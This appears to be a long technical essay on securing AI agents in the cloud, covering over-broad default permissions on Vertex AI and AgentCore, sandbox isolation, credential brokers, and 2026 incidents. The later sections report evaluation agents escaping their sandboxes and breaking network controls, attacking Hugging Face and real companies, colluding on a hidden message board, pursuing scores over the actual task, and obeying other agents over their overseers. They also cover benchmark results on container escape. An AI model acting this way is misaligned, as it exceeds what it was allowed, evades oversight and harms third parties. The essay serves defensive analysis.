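In *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user named oumaima could not work out which identity a deployed agent was using after Google's platform refused one of the agent's calls. Another user suggested granting the missing permission to the service agent. This would probably have fixed the error, but it would also have given the permission to any other agent using the shared identity.

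#### What the credentials opened

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) reports what someone could do with the service agent's credentials. To get them, the team wrote and deployed an agent with a tool that read them from the metadata service.

The credentials gave read access to the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent built to summarize one folder of reports could therefore have read the customer's payroll files if they were in any of those buckets.

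Unit 42 also used the credentials to download private container images that form the core of Google's agent service, and to list other private images it had not known about. Ordinary customer accounts could not open the repositories that held these images. The team then accessed storage in the Google-managed project that hosted its agent, where it found deployment files that named further internal Google projects and buckets.

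Google's systems blocked access to a restricted bucket named in those files. Google told the team that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the images used in production, so an attacker could not have used this route to plant code in other customers' agents.

The credentials' OAuth scopes, which limit the Google APIs a token can be used with, also included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not narrow them. The scopes alone did not expose anyone's email, because a caller also needs a separate permission that Google does not grant by default. But if an administrator granted that permission, the scopes would not block access.

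#### Users with few permissions

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, describes two ways for a human user with limited rights on the same platform to act as a service agent with more rights.

In one escalation path, a user with permission to update an existing agent can change the code of its tools, and the new code runs as the service agent. Shparaga and Hasson could then read the project's chat sessions, the agents' memories and the contents of storage buckets, none of which the user's own permissions covered. Changing code that already runs under a stronger role is a familiar form of privilege escalation. The remedy is to treat permission to update an agent as equivalent to having all the permissions of the agent's identity.

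The other involves Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads large computations over many machines. Google's console offered an administrator shell on the main machine even to users with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which is supposed to be read-only. The credentials of a different service agent, attached to that machine, let the researchers read and write to storage and to tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. This service agent also had permission to create credentials for other accounts, but the scope of its token blocked those operations.

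The Ray finding is arguably the worst of the set. Administrators give out read-only roles freely because they expect them to be harmless, but this one led to permission to change data. The finding is less specific to AI agents than the others because people use the affected computing service for many kinds of work.

#### Google's responses

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that both services were "working as intended", but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. In response to Unit 42, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* also says Google addressed the issue by changing its documentation. Google also changed how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's demonstration code may no longer work, but Unit 42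 does not describe that change as a fix.

Google recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account and grant it only the permissions the AI agent needs. It also offers a newer option, agent identity, which gives each agent its own identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* calls this "a more secure principal than service accounts".

By default, an agent with its own identity can use models and access its own logs, sessions and memories. Google binds the agent's access tokens to a certificate in its runtime, so a stolen token doesn't work elsewhere. This would hinder the kind of theft Unit 42 demonstrated. The binding doesn't limit an agent that misuses its access from inside the runtime, where the token remains valid, so the agent's permissions still have to be narrow.

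### The findings on the permission graph

All four findings involve permissions that were broader than the work required, but the paths differ.

| Finding | Who starts | How the access grows | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore toolkit | An agent with the default role | Broad permissions, plus edges to every interpreter and agent | Other agents' memory and images, and the roles of any custom interpreters |
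| Vertex AI, Unit 42 | Code inside a deployed agent | The code takes the credentials of the agent's own identity | All storage in the customer's project, and private Google images |
| Vertex AI, XM Cyber | A user who may update an agent | The user changes code that runs as the service agent | Chats, memories and storage in the project |
| Ray on Vertex AI | A user with a read-only role | A shell on a machine that has a service agent attached | Reading and writing storage and BigQuery |

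The two XM Cyber findings are privilege escalation in the ordinary sense, with an edge from a weak user to a strong service agent.

Unit 42 calls its Vertex AI findings privilege escalation, a label that fits one part of them better than the other. Within the customer's project, excess privilege is the more exact term, because the agent already ran as the service agent. Reading the credentials made its permissions easier to use but did not move it to a stronger identity. Access to the private images was an escalation against Google, because Google had closed them to customers and a customer could reach them by deploying an agent.

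AgentCore's default role has both problems. It grants access to all memory stores and images, an excess privilege that an attentive reviewer could see in the agent's own policy. It also lets the agent reach interpreters with more privileged roles. Because this depends on other roles in the account, a reviewer would need a complete graph of the account's roles and permissions to find it.

The best place to intervene also differs. On AgentCore, replacing the wildcards with specific resource names removes most of the unwanted edges at once. On Vertex AI, giving each agent its own identity weakens the node at the end of the path. An attacker may still be able to change an agent's code, but the changed code would have only that agent's access.

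### Who should fix the defaults

The providers say customers are responsible for permissions. Under the division of responsibilities that AWS publishes, AWS secures the infrastructure and the isolation of the microVMs, while the customer handles access controls, the agent's code and protection against prompt injection.

There are good reasons for this division. Only the customer knows what an agent is supposed to do and which databases it will need. A developer who tries out an agent in an empty test account risks little, and AWS's warning is clear.

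The researchers answer that many people will never read the warning. AppSec Labs' *there is no safe starter kit* criticizes AWS for responding to the findings by clarifying the documentation. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from June 2026, argues that companies that missed the warning when they deployed their agents are exposed in production. A warning also doesn't change existing roles. If customers start relying on a prototype, it keeps its test role until somebody replaces that role.

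This argument depends on people keeping the defaults, and there is little direct evidence that they do so on agent platforms. Neither Unit 42 nor XM Cyber counted how many production agents run under a default identity. It is plausible that people keep them, because the study of AWS Lambda applications found that nearly half had more permissions than they needed, and AWS's own tutorial tells newcomers to accept the default values.

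The providers' best argument, that only the customer knows what the agent needs, also applies to only some of the permissions. It applies to customer databases, because there is no way to predict which one an agent will use. But the toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image repository, so it could include their names in the role instead of a wildcard. AWS's advice for production includes an example policy that limits image downloads to one agent's repository.

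Access to interpreters and other agents could be off by default. A developer who needed it would get an error, look it up and add a single permission. This is slightly less convenient, but it leaves the decision to the person who knows whether the access is needed. AWS similarly advises customers who write their own roles to start with no permissions and add only what each task requires.

The argument that customers are responsible is least convincing for Google's private images and the fixed OAuth scopes. A customer could avoid Google's service agent by choosing another identity, but only Google could change the service agent's access to Google's repositories.

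All the companies that published these findings sell security products or services. The Unit 42 reports advertise Palo Alto Networks products that look for over-privileged agents. Palo Alto Networks also has a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud, one of the providers it criticized, according to a report linked by SecurityWeek. Security companies benefit when readers are worried, which may explain names like "God Mode" and "double agent".

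The incentives are a reason to distrust the tone more than the facts. AWS confirmed the central claim about its toolkit in stronger words than a company would normally use about its own product. Google disputed whether the behaviour XM Cyber reported was a fault but, according to Shparaga and Hasson, did not deny that it happened.

### The defaults by December 2026

AWS now recommends the newer AgentCore CLI, which reached version 1.0 in October 2026, in place of the starter toolkit. But the policies the CLI generates also grant broad access, so AWS tells customers not to use them in production either.

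The early December version of AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* contains an execution role with no wildcard access to memory stores, interpreters or other agents, but the role still allows an agent to download images from every repository in the account's region. This published role is weak evidence that AWS narrowed the toolkit's default, because a documented policy can differ from the one the software generates. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* for May to November 2026 announce no such narrowing, and Mitigant was still using the toolkit's wildcard role for its test attacks in June.

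AWS has added more ways for customers to restrict access, though these protect only customers who set them up. Since October 2025, an administrator can restrict sessions that share one execution role to their own data. In November, AWS added support for organization-wide limits on access to AgentCore resources, so a central security team no longer has to correct each agent separately. By March 2026, customers could also attach resource-based policies to memory stores, as Jinno found in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*. The owner of a memory store can use such a policy to shut out other agents, even if their roles have wildcard permissions.

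Google's agent identity feature has matured over the same period. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *搭配 Vertex AI Agent Engine 使用代理程式身分* recommended it only for test environments, and the current version omits that advice. Developers must still select agent identity when they create an agent. Otherwise the agent runs as a service agent or service account, as before.

Choosing agent identity also doesn't guarantee narrow permissions. Google Cloud lets an administrator grant a role to all agents in a project or organization with a single command. Google suggests doing this for routine needs such as logging, but granting access to data one agent at a time. An administrator who grants data access to all agents at once will give each of them the same broad access that the shared service agent had.

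## Sandboxing an agent that can call infrastructure APIs

Narrower roles limit what an agent can ask the control plane to do, while sandboxing restricts the agent on the machine where it runs.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes two boundaries of a sandbox. The boundary with the host machine protects the host's files and programs. The boundary with the network protects the data inside the sandbox and the outside systems that an agent might attack. Comparisons of sandboxes tend to concentrate on the host boundary, but an agent that manages cloud infrastructure can do more harm across the network.

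### Containers and the shared kernel

A program must go through the operating system's kernel to use almost anything outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection. Its requests to the kernel are called system calls. On a Linux server, one kernel handles the system calls of every container and uses several features to isolate the containers from each other.

Namespaces give each container its own view of the machine, with its own processes, file tree and network connections. Cgroups limit the memory and processor time the container can use. System-call filters reject requests that the program shouldn't need, such as one to load a new driver into the kernel.

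All these features belong to the same kernel, so a single bug in it can defeat them all. *Aquifer* (2026) notes that one kernel vulnerability can compromise every customer on a shared server. Bad configuration can also break the isolation, even when the kernel has no bug. An administrator might run a container in privileged mode, let it write to the host's folders, or give it access to the software that manages containers. Marchand and colleagues count these among the most common weaknesses and the easiest to exploit.

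The last of these mistakes is tempting with a deployment agent, because its job may include building and starting containers. If the agent uses the host's container software for this, it can control the host. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* reports that Docker recommends microVMs for autonomous programs that need to use its software extensively but can't be trusted with the host. Each microVM has its own copy of Docker.

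Some sandboxes apply rules to an ordinary process without creating a container. For example, Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS can limit a process to certain folders. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock with system-call filters and a supervisor program that handles cases the fixed rules can't settle, such as whether to allow a particular network destination. This sandbox also relies on the host's kernel being secure, and it isn't meant to withstand attacks that exploit kernel vulnerabilities.

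### A kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. A companion process, the Gofer, provides access to files. An attacker who finds a bug in the Sentry still faces the host's kernel, and can reach only the limited set of system calls that the Sentry may make.

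gVisor still relies on the host's kernel for some operations, so *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates its isolation below that of containers that run in virtual machines.

gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for existing programs to work. Wang and Zheng mention trouble with build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. The technical blog Adam the Automator adds that gVisor supports only selected versions of NVIDIA's graphics drivers.

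How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor on Kubernetes, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20 to 40% for sequential file reads. Neither made much difference for those agents, because the language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. An agent that spends its time compiling large programs would probably slow down more.

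### MicroVMs

The processor's virtualization features separate a virtual machine's memory, including its kernel's, from the host's. A program called a virtual machine monitor emulates the devices that this kernel expects, such as a disk and a network card. An attacker inside the virtual machine can look for bugs in the code for each emulated device, so a microVM has few emulated devices.

AWS built Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, for its Lambda service. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that Firecracker keeps network and disk devices but omits others, including USB and graphics processors. Ordinary Linux software usually works because the guest runs a real Linux kernel. However, an agent that needs a graphics processor requires a different monitor.

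An agent that takes over the kernel inside a microVM controls only that microVM. To reach the host, it must also find a flaw in the monitor, in the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines, or in the processor. Kata Containers, an open-source project, provides this isolation in Kubernetes by running containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

### Start-up time and overhead

Published start-up times for the same software differ widely. Wang and Zheng give approximate times for several sandboxes. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing virtual machine system, measured some of the same sandboxes.

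| Sandbox | Start-up in Wang and Zheng | Start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* | What stands between the agent and the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Not measured | Rules enforced by the host's kernel |
| Docker container | 300 ms | 570 ms | Rules enforced by the host's kernel |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 680 ms | The Sentry, then the host's kernel |
| Kata Containers | Not measured | 1,900 ms | A virtual machine |
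| Firecracker | 100 ms | 2,400 ms | A virtual machine |

Firecracker is faster than Docker in one column and about four times slower in the other. Much of the gap is probably due to the extra software used in the slower measurement to run ordinary container images in Firecracker. Docker quotes a startup time of 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MB of memory overhead for Firecracker, but warns that these figures don't apply to its own microVMs, which use a different virtual machine monitor.

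An agent's libraries and data must also load before it can start work. *Readie* (2026) shortens this step with snapshots, saved copies of an environment's memory taken after loading has finished. *Aquifer* calls snapshots the main remedy for slow starts in microVMs.

The ranking changes under heavy load. *Nanvix* (2026) replayed bursts of requests on one server, starting a new sandbox for each request. Plain processes handled 4,310 requests a second, Firecracker 43.1 and gVisor 8.62. The test is deliberately extreme and comes from the developers of a rival system, but it shows why a provider with many short jobs cares about more than the start-up time of a single sandbox.

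Memory use is the other large overhead. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) observe in *Tide* that an agent's microVM is nearly idle while it waits for the language model, but keeps the memory its last tool used. They changed the agent's software to report which memory the host could take back. On six test tasks, this reduced memory use by 34 to 45%, depending on the agent product, and made the agents 1 to 5% slower.

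Even a two-second sandbox startup hardly matters for an agent that works on one task for ten minutes. The delay becomes noticeable if every command gets a new sandbox, since an agent may run dozens of commands a minute.

### Which products use which

The sandboxes built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build belong to the group that Prasakis describes as relying on the host's kernel or on a programming language's isolation. They run on developers' computers, where fast startup and easy access to the user's files are valuable.

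Hosted services more often use microVMs, because they run code from many customers on the same servers. Amazon's AgentCore, E2B and Vercel Sandbox all do this. Docker Sandboxes runs microVMs on the developer's own machine. Marchand and colleagues similarly found that large providers typically use Firecracker or gVisor, while many open-source agent tools use standard Docker containers.

Cluster administrators can choose between ordinary containers, gVisor and Kata. Microsoft's Azure offers Kata in its Kubernetes service, according to Adam the Automator. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) combines Red Hat's sandboxed containers with NVIDIA's OpenShell, because each covers a different part of the problem. Janet Kuo, an engineer quoted in the OpenInfra Foundation's publication Superuser, says agents that run generated code or shell commands need a separate kernel, while those that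 only summarize text may be fine in standard containers. A deployment agent belongs in the first group.

Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's own professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that agents should always run in a sandbox and that organizations should use several layers of isolation, because an agent may find and exploit a weakness in one.

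The advice includes a four-level scale for isolating an agent from other workloads, ranging from no isolation to dedicated hardware. A container or microVM on a shared server falls short of the top level. A hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) gives more confidence than a container because the processor helps to enforce the separation. NVIDIA advises developers to keep the sandbox's kernel separate from the host's by using a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine.

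A second scale covers network isolation, from unrestricted access to no external network, with the language model hosted locally. An agent that manages a cloud can't work at the most isolated level because it has to reach the control plane, so its safety depends heavily on which connections its owner allows.

### Controlling outgoing traffic

The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and permitting only the connections an agent needs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* also reports. Commonly, the sandbox can reach outside services only through a proxy. When a program in the sandbox tries to connect to a service, the proxy opens the connection only if the service's name is on an allow-list.

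Filtering traffic by network address would be too crude, because many unrelated services can share one address. Filtering by service name is better, but the name doesn't show what the agent is asking the service to do. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy must decrypt requests to read them. To make this possible, an administrator installs an extra certificate that makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy. Wang and Zheng make this step optional in their system.

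Even a decrypted request can be hard to classify. Kubernetes deletions use the HTTP DELETE method, so a simple rule can block them. Many AWS services instead put the action's name inside the request, so a proxy has to parse that service's format to tell starting a server from deleting one.

The proxy is also a target. It sits outside the sandbox and processes data that the agent controls, so a bug in it could give the agent a way out. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it also has access to every password and document that passes through. Keeping the proxy small, updating it promptly and running it in its own isolated environment reduce the risk. Prasakis mentions an OpenAI agent that got past its network controls through a chain of vulnerabilities.

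An allow-list can also permit more than intended. Customers of a cloud storage service, including an attacker, may all use the same web address, so an agent allowed to contact that address could upload a company's files to someone else's account. Some cloud providers let customers restrict a private connection to their own accounts, which prevents this better than a list of domain names.

Customers of a managed platform also depend on the provider's description of its network controls. Unit 42 found that the isolated network mode of AgentCore's code interpreter still let data out, although AWS had described it as having no external access. AWS changed its documentation to describe the remaining access, and recommends its private-network mode to customers who need complete isolation. Unit 42 adds that customers often give interpreters powerful roles because they trust the sandbox, but it gives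 no figures.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Rules for outgoing traffic may not cover the metadata service, because its address is inside the cloud machine, so an administrator has to block it separately. In February 2026 AWS made the session-based version of the service the default for newly deployed AgentCore agents, but that version still gives credentials to code running inside the machine. Blocking the service removes that source of credentials, so an agent that has to call cloud APIs then needs another way to prove its identity.

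A credential broker lets a sandboxed agent call infrastructure APIs without receiving the key. The broker runs outside the sandbox and holds the key. The agent sends it a request without a credential, and the broker checks the request, adds proof of identity and passes it on. The agent then receives the result. For AWS, the broker must sign the request with the key, so it has to see the complete request.

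*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test of this arrangement. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials, or in the request itself. A request from the sandbox to GitHub still succeeded under an authenticated identity, because a vault outside the sandbox had added the credential. All 16 checks gave the intended result. They show that the agent could use a credential without seeing it, but not that it would use the credential well.

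The broker can become a confused deputy. If it adds an administrator's key to every request, the agent has an administrator's power without having the key. The broker must therefore refuse some requests, and it has to match permissions to the task to decide which ones. In *CapSeal* (2026), the broker issues the agent a limited right to make certain kinds of call and then carries out the calls itself, an approach close to Hardy's capabilities.

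A broker also concentrates risk, since an attacker who breaks into it may get the credentials of every agent it serves. Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use them. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requests AWS credentials that last 15 minutes, the shortest session AWS supports. That is still long enough for a single destructive call like the one at PocketOS.

### Short-lived environments and separate accounts

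Many platforms destroy an agent's environment after each task or session. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. Destroying the environment also removes any malicious files an attacker left in it, but it doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as opening a port in a cloud network or creating a user.

A separate cloud account can serve as an outer boundary. On AWS, a role can normally act only on resources in its own account, unless another account explicitly grants it access. The account-wide wildcards in AgentCore's starter toolkit cover far fewer resources if a company gives each team's agents a separate account.

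With this separation, engineers may have to copy data between accounts, pay for duplicate services and maintain more configuration. They will also want some connections, such as a pipeline that deploys to both accounts. Each connection can become an edge in the permission graph, so an administrator has to include roles in other accounts when working out what an agent can reach.

### An administrator key in a perfect microVM

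Suppose a company runs a deployment agent in a microVM that nothing can escape. The agent has unrestricted internet access and an administrator key for the company's cloud account, which contains the production systems. The company asks it to remove an old test service.

The agent mistakes the production database for part of the test service. One of its tools signs a deletion request with the key and sends it to the control plane. The control plane verifies the key, checks that an administrator may delete databases, and carries out the request on machines elsewhere in the cloud. The agent never touches the microVM's host. It could delete nearly everything in the account the same way, including the backups. Deletion protection would only add a step, because an administrator can turn it off.

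The microVM worked as designed and kept the agent's code away from the host, but the deletion happened elsewhere. Each row of the table below changes one measure in this example.

| Change | What it stops | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Run the microVM on dedicated hardware | Interference between the agent and other workloads on a shared server | Delete everything in the account |
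| Block all outgoing traffic | Every call to the control plane, including the ones the task needs | Work on files in the sandbox, if the model runs locally |
| Allow connections only to the cloud's API | Sending the key directly to an unapproved service | Delete everything in the account |
| Block the metadata service | Obtaining the machine's own credentials | Delete everything with the key it already has |
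| Move the key to a broker that accepts any call | Theft of the key from the sandbox | Delete everything through the broker |
| Have the broker accept only approved calls | Deletions outside the approved list | Misuse the approved calls |
| Replace the key with one that lasts 15 minutes | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Delete everything in the first 15 minutes |
| Destroy the environment after the task | Secrets and malicious files carrying over to the next task | Delete everything during the task |
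| Move production to an account the key can't reach | Deletion of production | Delete everything in its own account |
| Replace the administrator role with one for the test service | Deletion of anything else, if the role can't reach a stronger one | Damage the test service |

Four changes protect the production database in this example. One blocks all network access, which also prevents the agent from doing its job. The other three use a broker, a separate account or a narrow role to limit which calls the control plane receives or accepts. A separate account protects production even if somebody writes the agent's role carelessly, but it doesn't protect other resources in the agent's own account. A narrow role protects those too, provided whoever writes it understands what each permission allows.

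The remaining measures are still worth having because stolen keys and attacks on the host are also risks. Goel similarly recommends combining sandboxing with rules about which tools an agent may use, since a sandbox alone can't prevent prompt injection.

### When the agent can change its own limits

An agent that can create infrastructure may be able to create a machine outside its sandbox. It could give that machine unrestricted internet access and a stronger role, and the sandbox would not restrict the new machine. The agent might also be able to edit the network rules around its own sandbox if they belong to the account it manages.

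The owner can prevent the agent from undoing the controls on outgoing traffic by keeping the proxy, the broker and the network rules in an account that the agent's role can't change. Policies on the agent's account should also require every new server to use an approved network and role. Otherwise the agent can undo those controls with a single permitted call.

An agent can bypass the broker if it finds another credential, as the one at PocketOS did, and the network lets it connect directly to the control plane. *Sovereign Execution Broker* addresses this in Kubernetes by adding a check at admission control that rejects any change without a valid, single-use approval from the broker. Admission control doesn't cover reads, so an agent with such a credential might still obtain the cluster's stored passwords. Blocking direct connections from the sandbox to the control plane would stop those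 reads as well.

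## March to December 2026: sandboxes against stronger models

Brokers, proxies and network rules protect outside systems only while the agent can't break through them. In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) published a benchmark of how well language models can break out of containers. Four months later, two AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked other organizations' systems during security tests.

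### SandboxEscapeBench

The benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. In each one, a model can run commands inside a container and has to read a secret text on the machine that hosts the container. The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. Four are in orchestration (how Kubernetes manages containers), eight in the runtime (the software that starts and configures containers), and six in the kernel. The host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still cut off from the researchers' real computers.

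The researchers told each model that it was in a container and should get out, but not which weakness to look for. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour. Each model had five trials at each task, or 90 in total, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per trial.

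OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did well at levels 1 and 2, which consist largely of configuration mistakes like those in real agent software. At level 3 each succeeded in 40% of trials, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many trials cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

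Models with higher version numbers did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its trials. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But in 92.3% of its failed trials, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out, often after raising doubts about authorization, so its score may partly reflect unwillingness to escape.

The models also found and used four ways out that the researchers had not planned, which came from mistakes in the test setup and which the researchers later closed. In a similar case in 2024, a model used a management API that OpenAI had left exposed.

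#### The update two months later

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task in the benchmark at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5.

The updated paper compares this result with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the original results give 49%, which is the share of all trials that succeeded. The paper doesn't explain the 56%, but it would match Opus 4.5 solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once. If Mythos Preview also had 90 trials, its 14 failures leave 76 successes, or 84%. The improvement is therefore from 49% to about 84% of trials or, probably, from 56% to 100% of tasks. Some of it may come from allowing the newer models 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times as many as before.

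In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the model's actions had crashed the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's access. A crash would still harm the owner of a production server.

These results come from containers with known weaknesses and no monitoring or intrusion detection, so the models didn't need to avoid detection. The benchmark excludes hypervisor escapes, so it does not measure how well microVMs contain a model. It also doesn't test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained system, or whether it would try to escape without being told to.

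### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July incidents provided evidence on both of those last questions. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not know who was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

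OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous hacking. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, which caused most of the damage.

The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog proxy that OpenAI hosted in its research environment. Although no one had asked them to, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to make it send their own requests to the internet.

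#### What the agents reached

OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers (machines that process datasets), took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster.

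Several of these steps relied on cloud permissions as well as software flaws. The agents got temporary credentials for Hugging Face's machines from the metadata service, and what they could do next depended on each identity's permissions. One agent had narrow permissions. It could read information about the machine it had entered, but the control plane refused its requests to read the cluster's secrets or list its other resources. Another agent found a stored credential for the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters, which let it look up resources across a whole cluster.

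The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. By 19 July they had become administrators of a Kubernetes cluster in its research environment and obtained credentials for its cloud services. Although they had started without internet access, they now had enough control over the infrastructure to change its network boundary. They used the credentials to create public load balancers, which pass internet traffic on to servers, and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

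#### Why they did it

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board in the proxy, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

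Many of these agents had tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

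OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents recognized that they were going beyond their task and refused to take part. Others had the same doubts but continued after another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told them to go ahead.

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran an openly available model on their own machines.

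OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A proxy outage, and evidence that someone had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the proxy and resumed security tests two days later |
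| 19 July | An alert about unusual API calls involving identities | Staff stopped ExploitGym and connected it with the Hugging Face attack the next day |

OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

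#### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened admission control on its clusters. OpenAI removed the proxy from the research environment and began requiring microVMs there. It also added a second, independent layer of network controls and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

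OpenAI also paused some training and is teaching its models to stop when a task is broken. In a preliminary experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. This is encouraging, but it doesn't reduce the risk in tests that run without those safeguards.

### Anthropic's open connection

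OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

All three occurred in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Claude's task was to find a hidden text by breaking into a fictional target. To measure the models' abilities, Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its products, but it had kept the models' safety training.

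According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Claude did not have to bypass any control to reach the internet, because none enforced the isolation that the prompt described.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

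Anthropic found these incidents only by reading old transcripts. The two affected organizations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, although PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Six runs in 141,006 is roughly one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show how often Claude would attack a real system it could reach, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. The count was also incomplete, because in August Anthropic discovered more transcripts of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, which made it a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

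### Huang's reading, layer by layer

Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, analyzes both companies' cases in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents* (2026). He finds that both involve all seven MAESTRO layers but have nearly opposite causes.

Huang argues that in OpenAI's case the infrastructure (layer 4) had a real control, but the agents broke it because the model (layer 1) pursued a high score rather than the intended task. Huang calls this an alignment failure, meaning the model's behaviour departed from what its developers wanted. Better infrastructure could contain such a model but would not correct its behaviour.

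In Anthropic's case, layer 4 was misconfigured and contradicted the evaluation prompt, which Huang assigns to layer 5. The model was told it was offline but had evidence that it was online, and it chose wrongly between the two. Huang calls this an operations failure that competent infrastructure work would have prevented.

Layer 6, security and compliance, failed in both cases. Huang accepts that a company has to switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. But a company can remove the filter that makes a model refuse to hack and still keep the monitor that stops a run when the model contacts an outside machine.

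#### OpenAI's case had operational failures too

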